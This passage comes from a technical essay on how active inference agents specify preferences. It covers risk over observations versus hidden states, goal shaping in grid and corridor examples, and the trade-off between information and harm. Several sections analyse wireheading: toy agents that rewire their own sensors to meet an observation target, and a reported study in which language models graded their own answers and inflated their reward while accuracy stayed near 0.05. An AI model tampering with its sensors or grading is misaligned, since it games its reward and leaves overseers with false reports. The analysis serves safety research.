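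No finite β makes the agent refuse every risk. A small probability p of harm lowers the scaled expected reward by βp but adds about p(1 + ln(1/p)) to the entropy, and ln(1/p) exceeds any fixed β once p is small enough. The evidence objective avoids this problem because it ranks policies by expected reward at every positive β, since multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking.

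### Plans that depend on what happens

In the limit just described, the agent compares fixed sequences of actions, and the best fixed sequence is not always the best plan. In control theory, a plan is *Bellman optimal* if, for every state and time, it specifies an action that gives the highest expected reward from there on. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard active inference scheme, which chooses actions by Bayesian model average, is Bellman optimal in the limit of large β when the agent plans one step ahead, but the guarantee fails for longer horizons.

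Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors and then open one of two boxes. The left corridor leads with equal chance to a red room or a blue room. A prize worth 1 is in the first box if the room is red and in the second if it is blue. The right corridor leads to a room where either box is worth 0.8. An agent that goes left and looks at the colour before choosing a box always gets the prize. But the standard scheme scores "left, then first box" and "left, then second box" separately, and each yields the prize only half the time. With a large β, an agent using this scheme goes right and gets 0.8.

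A stronger preference for reward can reduce the reward the standard agent collects. On the whole-sequence definition of G, each plan that goes left has 0.69 nats of entropy, and the plans that go right have none. This entropy makes up for the expected loss of 0.3 in reward when β is below about 2.3. At β = 2, the agent goes left because of the entropy, replans when it sees the colour and collects 1. At β = 3, it goes right and collects 0.8. A sharper target improves the standard agent's choice among fixed sequences, but it also gives less weight, relative to reward, to the entropy that had led the agent to a place where it could use what it saw.

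The recursive score in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen by then. For states the agent can see, Da Costa and colleagues write the score as

G(a_t | s_t) = KL[Q(s_{t+1} | a_t, s_t) ‖ C(s_{t+1})] + E[G(a_{t+1} | s_{t+1})]

At the last step, only the first term remains. The agent finds the best final action for every state it might reach, uses the scores of those actions to find the best action one step earlier, and works back to the present. In the example, it works out that it would open the first box in the red room and the second in the blue room, so it values the left corridor at 1.

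As β grows without limit, this becomes *backward induction*, a method that Da Costa and colleagues trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess. They prove that it gives Bellman optimal plans over any finite horizon, again assuming known transitions and exact inference of the state. They also predict that sophisticated inference will vastly outperform the standard scheme on most reward tasks. The advantage depends on how much chance or hidden information the task involves. If an agent knows its starting state and the result of every action, its observations tell it nothing new, so a fixed sequence of actions does as well as a plan that branches on what it observes.

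The optimality proof does not cover the shortcuts that make the method practical. Da Costa and colleagues note that the published version of sophisticated inference generally infers states only approximately. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) reports that implementations save time by not searching a branch further when the probability of an action falls below a threshold, such as 1/16. An agent that does this can miss a preferred outcome further along that branch, so its plan may not be optimal.

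Sophisticated inference does not stop the agent from reproducing the target's proportions either. When only one decision remains, it calculates the same G as standard active inference. With a target of 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for harm, both rank a 10% chance of harm above certain safety.

### A safeguard or a defect?

Stopping short of the best outcome may be an advantage. An evidence agent that is 99% sure of safety will keep acting to raise that probability for as long as it can, and if its model or target is wrong, that effort may do damage the designer did not foresee. Hafner and colleagues summarise minimising a KL divergence as "optimize a function but don't be too confident". They argue that the entropy term halts optimisation before it reaches a single point and allows for errors in the model. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, goes further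 and treats the drive to keep options open as at least as fundamental to agency as pursuing useful outcomes.

Besides stopping early, the divergence agent can have a reason to increase the risk of harm. If its chance of harm has fallen to 1%, its divergence from the target is 0.071, and it can reduce that by letting the chance rise back to 10%. An agent that accepted any risk below 10% would have no reason to do this. Entropy also protects poorly against a mistaken target, because the agent scores better for outcomes it finds hard to predict, whether or not the designer undervalued them.

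Kiefer's discussion of agents that maximise only the variety of their future actions and states shows how much their behaviour depends on how the designer models outcomes. In simulations, these agents avoid death because the designers represent it as a state in which nothing varies any more. Kiefer objects that in a more realistic physical model, entropy would increase as the agent broke down, so death should attract such an agent unless something else constrains it. A target distribution provides such a constraint, but the objective can still reward a harmful outcome for adding variety if the target gives that outcome a positive probability.

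Much of the moderation that people hope for comes from the target's shape and does not require the agent to match the target's proportions. In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) treat reward as something the agent observes and specify a distribution over preferred rewards. They point out that such a target need not favour ever more reward. If it peaks at 50 units, an evidence agent aims for 50 and has no reason to pursue 500. A divergence agent also tries to reproduce the spread around the peak.

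Useful exploration also does not require credit for every uncertain outcome. The agents of Tschantz and colleagues see the true state, so the implementation includes only the information gain about the parameters of the agent's model. On a mountain-car task that gave reward only at the goal, their agent reached optimal performance in a single trial. On average, a version without the information gain and one that sought out unpredictable transitions both explored too poorly to succeed. On a ball-in-cup task, all three did about equally well, probably because random movements were enough to find the goal. All three had some form of preference for reward, so the comparison concerns what drives exploration, not whether an agent should match its target.

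Another option is to reward randomness only in the agent's own actions. Hafner and colleagues show that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does this by including the environment's transition probabilities in the target. The entropy due to chance in the environment then cancels out of the divergence, leaving expected reward and a term for the randomness of actions. With rewards set to the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent comparing fixed policies would rank certain safety above the 10% gamble. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to seek information.

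Matching is therefore a defect for outcomes that a designer wants to avoid, because it makes the agent prefer some harm to none, and the designer can get moderation and curiosity in other ways. Matching suits tasks where the proportions are the goal, such as inspecting three sites 50%, 30% and 20% of the time so that nobody can predict the next visit. An evidence agent would always inspect the first site. So would a divergence agent that can reliably reach any site and always takes its best-scoring policy, because every policy then has a certain outcome and the first site scores best. To get the proportions, the designer has to make the agent choose its site at random, for example by drawing policies from the softmax with a precision of 1.

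## Should preferences be set over observations or over hidden states?

The lamp agent's target is set over the lamp's colour, which is an observation, but its designer presumably wants a working machine. The designer could instead set the target over the machine's condition, which is a hidden state, for example 0.86 for working and 0.14 for jammed. The target would then describe what should be true of the world, as far as the agent's model can represent it, rather than what the agent should sense.

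Researchers use both. Nuijten and colleagues (2026) and *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) set the target over states. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) rewrites G for observations, on the grounds that preferences often concern outcomes. The choice matters most when an agent can interfere with its own sensors.

### Risk over states

With a target C(s) over states, expected free energy becomes

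G_S(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

The first term is the *risk over states*, and the second is the same ambiguity as before. For the lamp, a target of 0.86 for a working machine corresponds, as before, to 0.8 for green. The two targets therefore describe the same goal, but they give different scores after a red light:

| | Reset | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations | 0.003 | 0.492 |
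| Risk over states | 0.008 | 1.077 |
| Ambiguity | 0.343 | 0.465 |
| G, observation target | 0.346 | 0.957 |
| G, state target | 0.351 | 1.542 |

The agent favours the reset under both targets, but more strongly under the state target. If it chooses between these two actions with a precision of 1, it resets with probability 0.65 under the observation target and 0.77 under the state target.

The state version is never lower than the observation version if the target and the model share a likelihood matrix. Champion and colleagues show this by adapting a proof from a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. One can split the divergence between the joint forecast and the joint target in two ways:

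KL[Q(o, s | π) ‖ C(o, s)]

= KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)] + Σ Q(s | π) KL[P(o | s) ‖ C(o | s)]

= KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + Σ Q(o | π) KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ C(s | o)]

With a shared likelihood matrix, P(o | s) and C(o | s) are identical, so the last term of the first split is zero. Risk over states then equals risk over observations plus the last term of the second split, which cannot be negative. Adding the ambiguity to each risk gives G_S and G respectively, so G_S is an upper bound on G.

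The gap between the two measures how often the agent would get the right observation from the wrong state, which an observation target ignores. For waiting, the gap is 0.585 nats. A green light after waiting would leave the agent only 53% sure that the machine works, whereas under the joint target 96% of green lights come from a working machine.

### Observation targets that no state target can produce

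A state target always implies an observation target, but the reverse can fail. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations. The first state produces the two observations with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the second with 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a designer wants the first observation with probability 0.8. If x is the target probability of the first state, then

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8

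The solution is x = 2, which leaves −1 for the second state. These numbers add up to one but are not probabilities. Rescaling them does not help, because the matrix is invertible, so the equation has no other solution.

The left side of the equation simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2x. As x runs from 0 to 1, the first observation's probability runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so only targets in that range are attainable. In general, a compatible observation target must be a weighted average of the columns of the likelihood matrix, where the weights are probabilities that sum to 1. A noisier sensor makes the columns more alike, which narrows the range of compatible targets. If every state produces its own observation without error, any observation target is compatible.

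For the lamp, the probability of green can range from 0.2 to 0.9. A target of 0.95 is higher than even a permanently working machine would achieve. The agent can still compute risk over observations against that target and choose the best available policy, but no target over hidden states corresponds to it, so the bound no longer applies.

### The unification problem

The literature writes expected free energy in four ways. Besides the two versions with ambiguity, there is information gain with pragmatic value, and a form that combines the entropy of the predicted states with an *expected energy*: −H[Q(s | π)] − E[ln C(o, s)]. Champion and colleagues ask whether a single definition can yield all four, which they call the *unification problem*. Their results, with a shared likelihood matrix throughout, are:

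| | G defined with risk over observations | G defined with risk over states |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | Recovered (definition) | Not recovered (lower bound) |
| Information gain and pragmatic value | Recovered (equal) | Not recovered (lower bound) |
| Risk over states + ambiguity | Recovered (upper bound) | Recovered (definition) |
| Entropy and expected energy | Recovered (upper bound) | Recovered (equal) |
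| Has a published justification | No | Yes |

The justification in the last row assumes that the agent aims to make its predicted states match its target at some future time, so it supports only the state version. Under the physics-based argument described earlier, all four forms coincide, but only when sensing has no noise.

The first column looks better than it is, because two of its four entries are upper bounds rather than equalities. A low upper bound guarantees a low G, but the policy with the lowest bound need not have the lowest G, as the rewired lamp example below shows. Champion and colleagues count these entries on the grounds that minimising an upper bound also minimises G, which is too strong a claim.

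They add that the problem lies in the derivations and does not stop anyone from building a working agent. Standard implementations with small tables of states can use either kind of target and plan sensibly. Difficulties arise when a designer wants both kinds in one agent, or assumes that results from one definition hold for the other. They leave open whether agents that minimise one quantity behave differently from agents that minimise the other.

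### Changing the sensor instead of the world

The two kinds of preference can produce very different behaviour. For example, the lamp agent could have a third action, which leaves the machine jammed but rewires the lamp so that it always shows green. The model would then need a third state, "jammed with a rewired lamp", whose column in the likelihood matrix is 1 for green and 0 for red. The observation target is still 0.8 for green. We can set the state target to 0.85 for working, 0.14 for jammed and 0.01 for rewired, which again implies a probability of about 0.80 for green.

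| | Reset | Rewire |
|---|---|---|
| G, observation target | 0.346 | 0.223 |
| G, state target | 0.360 | 4.605 |

The agent with the observation target rewires the lamp, and the agent with the state target resets the machine. The rewired lamp scores well because it is nearly always the preferred colour and perfectly predictable. Strengthening the preference for green to a target of 0.99 increases the advantage of rewiring from 0.12 to 0.67 nats.

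An observation target of 0.8 does not distinguish the designer's goal from its opposite. A machine that never works also produces green with probability 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8 if its lamp is ordinary 25% of the time and rewired 75% of the time. Rewiring also makes it possible to meet the target of 0.95, which an ordinary lamp cannot reach. If designers set an observation target outside the range an untampered sensor can produce, tampering may therefore be the only way to meet it.

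The AI safety literature calls this behaviour *wireheading*, after rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove that an agent whose reward depends only on observations does best by always tampering with them, if a tampering action is always available and always secures the maximum reward, and honest work earns less on average. Under these conditions, each step of honest work loses reward and gains nothing later. Pragmatic value is a reward of this kind, since it depends only on ln C(o).

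Information gain is a partial safeguard that a pure reward maximiser lacks. In the lamp example, the reset yields 0.113 nats of information and rewiring yields none, because a lamp that is always green provides no information. But rewiring improves pragmatic value by 0.236 nats, which outweighs the lost information.

Curiosity can also encourage an agent's first attempt to tamper with its sensors. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers a Bayesian agent that does not know whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on the number typed at a certain keyboard. The agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard once to find out. An active inference agent with a novelty term would have a similar reason to try an unfamiliar action on its sensors.

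### Do state targets prevent tampering?

The idea of attaching goals to inferred states predates this debate. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed it as a remedy for the *delusion box*, an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. Ring and Orseau (2011) had argued that several kinds of agent would use such a box, including reward maximisers and agents that seek a goal defined by observations.

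In Hibbard's first example, three on–off variables follow a repeating pattern, with random disruptions in 1% of steps. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but it doesn't, because overwriting would not raise its score and would remove the readings it needs to find the pattern again after a disruption. The score depends on the third variable as its model represents it. Hibbard supports the approach with two examples and does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

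Part of the argument does not carry over to standard active inference. Hibbard's agent values accurate readings because its later guesses depend on them. Standard expected free energy scores fixed sequences of actions, so losing a sensor does not make a plan's predicted states worse. With a state target, the agent may even gain by disabling the sensor. Suppose it can freeze the lamp on green while resetting the machine, and its target treats a frozen lamp as no worse than a normal one. Freezing the lamp leaves the machine's predicted states unchanged but removes all ambiguity, so it lowers G_S by 0.343 nats.

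The ambiguity term cannot distinguish an accurate sensor from a stuck one, because both produce predictable observations in a given state. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, the same term usefully draws the agent to food sources, where an observation reveals the hidden state of the food. For the lamp, the designer has to include the sensor's condition among the hidden states and give tampering a low target probability. It would also help to score plans that branch on later observations, since a blind agent could not adapt its actions.

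### When the goal distorts perception

An agent can deceive itself without tampering with its sensors. The lamp agent that used its target as its prior belief about the present state underestimated the chance of a jam, and the same error has been measured in a simulated robot arm. In *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022) studied a widely used controller whose belief about a joint's position settles between the sensor reading and the goal. When an obstacle blocked the arm, the sensor read −0.355 radians and the goal was −0.2. The controller's belief settled at −0.304, about a third of the way from the reading to the goal.

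They then moved the goal into a separate distribution over actions, so that it influenced what the arm did but not the controller's estimate of the arm's position. Over 100 simulated reaches with random collisions, the typical error in that estimate fell from 0.17 radians to 0.0005, and the overshoot after a collision fell from 44% to 12%. The old controller also overshot more because it kept increasing its effort while the arm was stuck. Without collisions, the new design did worse, taking 5.2 seconds to settle instead of 3.7 and overshooting by 8% instead of 0.1%.

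A state target in G avoids this bias as long as the agent uses it only to score plans.

### The model may be wrong or unreadable

A state target guides action well only if the agent's model infers the state accurately. Suppose somebody else rewires the lamp, and the agent's model has no state for a rewired lamp. After the red light, the agent gives the machine a 0.23 chance of working. If it waits and sees five green lights in a row, it raises that probability to 0.97, although the machine is still jammed.

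The agent can make the same mistake about its own actions. If it rewires the lamp and then sees only green, it may learn that rewiring repairs the machine. Suppose the target probability for the working state is 0.99 and the agent has learned to forecast a probability of 0.97 after rewiring. G_S is then 0.34 for rewiring and 0.49 for resetting, so the agent tampers with the lamp to get a working machine. It does this because its model cannot distinguish repairing the machine from making the lamp show green.

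Designers of agents built from deep neural networks may not know which internal state means "working". Champion and colleagues point out that the states such a network learns may mix several features and be hard to interpret, which makes it hard to specify preferences over them. Hibbard foresaw a version of this difficulty, in which a goal that the designer describes in advance may match nothing in the model that the agent later learns.

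Preferences are easier to specify over observations than over hidden states. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* notes that a designer needs only snapshots of the environment in the desired condition. But its survey found few active inference agents that use such targets, because high-dimensional observations such as camera images are hard to match. A common compromise in robotics is to feed preferred observations through the agent's inference model and use the resulting states as the target. The designer then doesn't have to interpret the states, but anything the model encodes in the same way as the snapshot will count as success.

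State targets are therefore better when the model is small, its states have known meanings, and it represents how sensors can fail. When the states are learned and the designer cannot interpret them, setting the target over states offers little assurance, and the designer needs either sensors that the agent cannot alter or independent sensors to check the agent's sensors against.

### The simulated paperclips

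A 2026 thought experiment concerns an agent that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. The agent has no direct access to the world, so it might represent this goal as *observing* as many paperclips as possible. It could then connect its sensors to a simulator that shows it an endless supply of imaginary paperclips, which would fully satisfy a target set over observations.

One answer is that evolution has favoured organisms whose preferred observations, such as a steady body temperature and enough food, normally go with staying alive. An animal that satisfied its preferences by fooling its senses would soon die, so the preferences that remain are hard to satisfy in harmful ways.

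This explains why animals have roughly suitable preferences, but it does not protect an agent that discovers a new way to fool itself. Natural selection acted on the opportunities for self-deception that animals' ancestors encountered, which did not include simulators. An artificial agent has no such history unless its designers reproduce something like it in training. The answer also fits poorly with human motivation, because people are often unsure what they want and change their minds, whereas the usual models fix preferences in advance. Defenders can reply that only the deepest preferences, such as for a certain body temperature, need to be fixed, and that a layered model could let the others change. But a preference for paperclips is not that basic, so the original agent would still be unprotected.

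Another answer is that people care about what is real and want their impressions to match it. This is a preference over hidden states, and it protects the agent only if the agent's model can tell real paperclips from simulated ones.

### What experiments have tested

There appears to be no published experiment in which an active inference agent could tamper with its own sensors. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes a toy example of wireheading, but its agent maximises reward and has no target distribution.

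The closest work on active inference concerns sensor faults that the agent did not cause. In *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021) froze one joint's position sensor on a simulated arm that also had a camera. Without fault detection, the controller blended the false reading with the camera's and stopped with that joint 0.17 radians from its goal. A second version estimated the arm's position separately from each source, identified the faulty sensor and ignored it after 60 milliseconds, which reduced the final error to 0.003 radians. A second sensor can therefore expose such a fault, but an agent with a reason to deceive itself might interfere with both sensors.

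Africa and Ting tested their result on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by letting each grade its own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Models whose self-assigned grades didn't count toward their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so the incentive explains only part of the inflation. These models were trained on reward and had no information gain term. No one has tested whether that term would restrain an active inference agent in the same position or lead it to experiment with the grading.

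## What happens when the target is too sharp, too flat or badly timed?

After deciding whether preferences should concern observations or hidden states, a designer still has to choose the probabilities. A *hard* target puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, while a *soft* target spreads it over several. The designer can also use the same target at every time step or give each step its own, so that the agent has intermediate goals. Torresan and colleagues call this second option *goal shaping*. A poor choice can make the agent prefer an untried plan to one it knows will work, or give every plan the same infinite score.

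### Four targets in a small grid

Torresan and colleagues tested all four combinations in a three-by-three grid. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. It could see which cell it was in, but it had to learn what its four actions did. Each episode had five steps, including the starting position, so the agent could make four moves. Only six of the 256 possible sequences of moves reach the goal, each with two moves right and two down.

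The hard targets put nearly all their probability on one cell, and the soft targets based each cell's probability on its distance from the goal. With goal shaping, the target for each step centred on the next cell along a route to the corner. Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes without a record of their own actions.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten agents succeeded from episode 8 onwards |
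| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Hard, without shaping | A large drop in success near episode 50, then a recovery; at the goal 14.2% of the time |
| Soft, without shaping | A deeper drop near episode 50, then a recovery; at the goal 15% of the time |

After the recovery, at least 60% of the unshaped agents reached the goal in most episodes. If the percentages in the last two rows are shares of all time steps, they cannot exceed 20%, because a successful agent is at the goal only in the last of its five steps. The two kinds of agent would then have succeeded in about 71% and 75% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

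The shaped agents with hard targets succeeded but learned less about the grid. They settled on one of the six routes and kept to it, while the unshaped agents found all six and ended with more accurate transition probabilities. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) describes a similar effect in simulated agents with bodily needs. Preferences never enter those agents' learning rule, but an agent that concentrates on a single need experiences fewer kinds of bodily state, so its estimates for the others stay close to their initial values.

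An experiment on a grid this small can show that an effect exists, but not how much it matters elsewhere. The grid had no obstacles, every move had a fixed result, and the agents could always see where they were. The comparison also favoured the shaped agents, because their designers had worked out a route beforehand and written it into the targets. Designers wouldn't know the route in advance for most problems worth giving to an agent.

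### Why an untried plan can beat one that works

The drop near episode 50 occurred because the unshaped agents had come to assign some failing policies a lower risk than any of the six successful ones. The agents had rarely tried those failing policies and did not know where they led, so their forecasts spread over many cells. A spread-out forecast is closer to a hard target than a confident forecast of being in the wrong cell.

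A corridor of four cells is enough to reproduce the effect. The agent starts in cell 1 and has three steps to reach cell 4. At every step, its target is 0.97 for cell 4 and 0.01 for each of the other cells. Suppose it knows that one policy will take it through cells 2, 3 and 4. Counting risk only, the first two steps cost −ln 0.01 each and the last costs −ln 0.97:

4.605 + 4.605 + 0.030 = 9.24 nats

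Now suppose that the agent has never tried a second policy and gives each cell a probability of 0.25 at every step. The risk of each step is

0.25 ln(0.25/0.97) + 0.75 ln(0.25/0.01) = 2.075 nats

The three steps of the known route add up to 6.23 nats, 3.02 more than the total for the untried policy. With a precision of 1, the agent is therefore about 20 times as likely to choose the untried policy, even though the known route is certain to succeed. The known route has a much lower value at the last step, 0.03 nats against 2.08, but its total is higher because it has to pass through two cells that count as failures under the target.

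The entropy of the untried policy's forecast lowers that policy's risk by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at every step. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes the preference for plans with varied future states as a bias toward staying flexible and not committing too early. In the corridor, though, the forecast is varied because the agent doesn't know which particular place the untried policy leads to.

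Torresan and colleagues see the effect as an extra drive to explore, on top of the novelty terms. The effect corrects itself if the agent tries the second policy and learns that it never leaves cell 1, because the policy's risk then rises to 13.8 nats. But the size of the bonus depends little on how much the agent can learn. If the agent begins with one count for each of the four possible results of a move, it expects to gain about 0.30 nats of information about that move from a single try. The risk term gives a bonus of the full 1.39 nats, and a novelty term would then add the 0.30 again.

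Two things kept the unshaped agents in the grid from failing more often. First, the variational free energy of a policy is high when the agent is unsure where the policy leads, and this offset some of the bonus. It helped only because the agents had no record of their actions. Second, the agents chose actions by Bayesian model average, which pools the policies that share a next move. The six successful policies all consist of moves to the right and down, so together they could outweigh a failing policy that was more probable than any one of them. Sometimes they didn't, and the agent made a wrong move.

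### Does a softer target help?

Torresan and colleagues recommend soft targets as an effective way to limit this error when there is no goal shaping. The corridor does not bear this out. The table gives the total risk of both policies under six targets:

| Target | Known route | Untried policy |
|---|---|---|
| Every step: 0.97 for cell 4, 0.01 for each other cell | 9.24 | 6.23 |
| Every step: 0.70 for cell 4, 0.10 for each other cell | 4.96 | 1.29 |
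| Every step: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for cells 1 to 4 | 3.73 | 0.37 |
| Every step: each cell 20 times as probable as the one before | 9.14 | 9.48 |
| Shaped: 0.97 for the next cell on the route, 0.01 for each other cell | 0.09 | 6.23 |
| Shaped: 0.70 for the next cell on the route, 0.10 for each other cell | 1.07 | 1.29 |

Lowering the target for cell 4 from 0.97 to 0.70 reduces both scores, but it widens the known route's disadvantage from 3.02 to 3.67 nats. Only the difference affects the agent's choice, so the softer target makes the error worse. With a completely flat target, the untried policy scores 0 nats, the best possible, because its forecast matches the target exactly, while the known route scores 4.16.

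A slope that rewards progress toward the goal helps, but it has to be steep. With the gentle slope in the third row, the known route is still 3.36 nats behind. The known route wins only if each cell is more than 16 times as probable as the one before it, which puts about 94% of the probability on the goal and makes the target hardly soft. A target without a slope can also work if it is extremely hard, with a probability below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for every cell except the goal.

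The grid results are no more encouraging. The drop near episode 50 was deeper with soft targets, and their overall advantage was under one percentage point. If that advantage is real, it probably comes from the slope, since the soft targets gave more probability to cells nearer the goal.

A larger experiment also suggests that slopes help. Nuijten and de Vries tested a version of their agent without information terms, so only its preferences guided it. This version swung a pendulum upright in all ten runs when the reward rose steadily toward the goal, but in none of ten when the reward was the same everywhere except near the goal.

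### Timing the goals

Goal shaping solves the corridor problem because the intermediate cells no longer count as failures. The known route then has a risk of 0.09 nats, while the untried policy's risk is still 6.23. But the designer has to know both the route and how long it takes. Suppose a stiff door delays the agent by one step, so that it is in cells 1, 2 and 3 when the targets are cells 2, 3 and 4. It misses every target, and its risk is 13.8 nats, the same as if it never moved. The untried policy again scores better, even though the agent is making steady progress.

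A shaped target can allow for delays. Suppose each step's target gives a probability of 0.70 to the scheduled cell, 0.28 to the cell before it and 0.01 to each of the others. The expected free energy is then 1.07 nats for an agent that is on time, 3.82 for an agent one step late and 3.97 for the untried policy. The late agent therefore keeps going, but by a margin of only 0.15 nats.

Spreading the probability evenly over the other cells is less useful. Even with shaping, the agent still favors the untried policy if the scheduled cell's probability is below about 0.68. This may help explain the weaker results of the shaped agents with soft targets. Torresan and colleagues found that the risks of all their policies settled between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear gap between successful and failing policies. When every move has a fixed result, no policy can match a spread-out target, so even the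 right route has a substantial risk.

A designer who knows when the agent should arrive but not how can also apply the target only at the final step. The known route then scores 0.03 nats and the untried policy 2.08 (lower is better). A longer plan also helps, because time spent at the goal improves the score. With a five-step plan in the corridor and the original hard target, the known route scores 9.30 nats and the untried policy 10.38. The agents in the grid had no spare steps to spend at the goal, since they planned four moves ahead and the shortest route took four moves.

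Neither remedy works if the goal lies beyond the end of every plan. Nuijten and de Vries's agent plans 40 steps ahead, but often cannot reach the goal from its starting point in that time. All the futures it can simulate then have the same preference score, so only the information terms distinguish its plans. Without those terms, the agent never reached the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four control problems, although random actions sometimes did. On one of the three, swinging up a two-jointed arm called the acrobot, the full agent explored 17% of a grid laid over the possible states, compared with 0.2% without the information terms.

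A proposed hierarchy would automate goal shaping by having an upper level set intermediate targets for the level below. But the upper levels make few decisions, so they have little to learn from. In preliminary tests, a third level had not learned its task after 100 episodes.

A slightly misplaced peak can also reduce performance. On the mountain-car problem, Nuijten and de Vries counted any position from 0.45 onwards as success, but their target peaked at 0.45, on a slope just below the hilltop. A car that drove over the top would have come to rest at the edge of the track, still inside the goal region. As the agent learned, it tried to stop on the slope instead, and the share of time it spent in the goal region fell from 66% in the second episode to 38% in the tenth.

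### The exchange rate between goals and information

Expected free energy adds preferences and information in the same unit, so the sharpness of the target determines how much of one the agent will give up for the other. Suppose a designer gives a harmful outcome a target probability of 0.0001 and nearly all the rest to a safe outcome. Certain harm then lowers pragmatic value by 9.2 nats, but a 1% chance of harm lowers it by only 0.09 nats. A clue that moves the agent from 50/50 to 72/28 on some question provides 0.10 nats of information, so the agent would accept a 1% chance of harm to get it, whether or not the answer was useful.

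Lowering the target probability of a harmful outcome has a limited effect, because the penalty grows only with the negative logarithm of that probability. To make the agent refuse a 1% chance of harm in return for 0.10 nats of information, the designer has to set the target probability below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth 0.69 nats, and making the agent refuse the same risk for that much information takes a target probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Few people who gave a disaster a target probability of 0.0001 would realise that they had also set how much information the agent would accept in exchange for risking it, or that the amount was so small.

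A designer can set the exchange rate explicitly by multiplying the information gain by a weight. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) call this weight the *curiosity coefficient* and ask how large it has to be. Their agent chooses experiments to learn an unknown quantity while keeping costs down. Its beliefs approach the truth if, at each step, at least one available experiment has a weighted information gain at least as large as its expected cost, and if the possible answers differ enough in their expected costs. The theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. It states that the error will be small after a given number of steps, but the proof bounds only the average error over the run, which guarantees a small error at some step but not necessarily at the last one.

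Their experiments show that the weight on curiosity can be too small or too large. In a small simulated problem, the agent learned the truth reliably only if the weight was large enough. In another, among weights that were large enough, smaller ones gave the best results because the agent wasted less effort on exploring. In a task that used sensors to study a chemical plume, the agent needed a larger weight when the readings revealed less about the quantity of interest, but too large a weight made its estimates worse.

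Li and colleagues also suggest how to change the coefficient over time. For learning, they suggest raising it when the expected information gain is small. For good decisions, they suggest lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. The expected gain is often small then too, so the two suggestions can conflict, and a designer has to decide which aim matters more.

Nuijten and de Vries varied the exchange rate in an agent that learns its model from scratch. They divided the logarithm of the target by a temperature τ, which leads to the same plans as multiplying the information gain by τ. At their usual setting, τ = 1, the goal has an advantage of about 6.9 nats over everything far from it. They made six runs at each setting and counted the runs that succeeded in the tenth episode:

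| τ | Advantage of the goal | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information terms) | – | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 69 nats | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.3 | 23 nats | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 1 | 6.9 nats | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | 2.3 nats | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 10 | 0.69 nats | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

When the target was too flat, some agents kept exploring instead of staying at the goal. A target ten times as sharp as usual did no harm, but an agent with the information terms removed altogether, which only maximises reward, failed on two of the problems. It still succeeded on the cart-pole because random movements often swing the light pole upright, so the agent finds the goal without looking for it.

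The agent's tolerance for sharp targets probably depends on the shape of the reward. Far from the goal the reward is constant, so plans that miss the goal all score the same on preference, and even a small weight on information is enough to decide between them. If the reward had sloped toward an inferior outcome, a sharp target could have kept the agent there.

For comparison, Nuijten and de Vries gave a reinforcement learning method an exploration bonus. The best weight for the bonus ranged from 0 to 10 across four problems, while one setting of the target worked for their agent on all four. The two methods differ in other ways, and all four problems have few variables and the same form of reward. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because the information terms grow with the number of variables and the preference does not.

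### Zeros, floors and limits

If no ordinary target probability penalizes harm enough, a designer might set the target probability of harm to exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a policy with any chance of harm has infinite expected free energy. An agent that can choose a policy with no chance of harm will always do so, so the zero works as an absolute prohibition.

But a learning agent rarely forecasts a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it starts with one count for each of four possible results and then sees 1,000 safe ones. It still gives the forbidden result a probability of 1 in 1,004. If that probability is above zero for every policy, all the scores are infinite, and the softmax can't turn them into probabilities. The agent then can't prefer a policy with a 0.1% chance of harm to one where harm is nearly certain.

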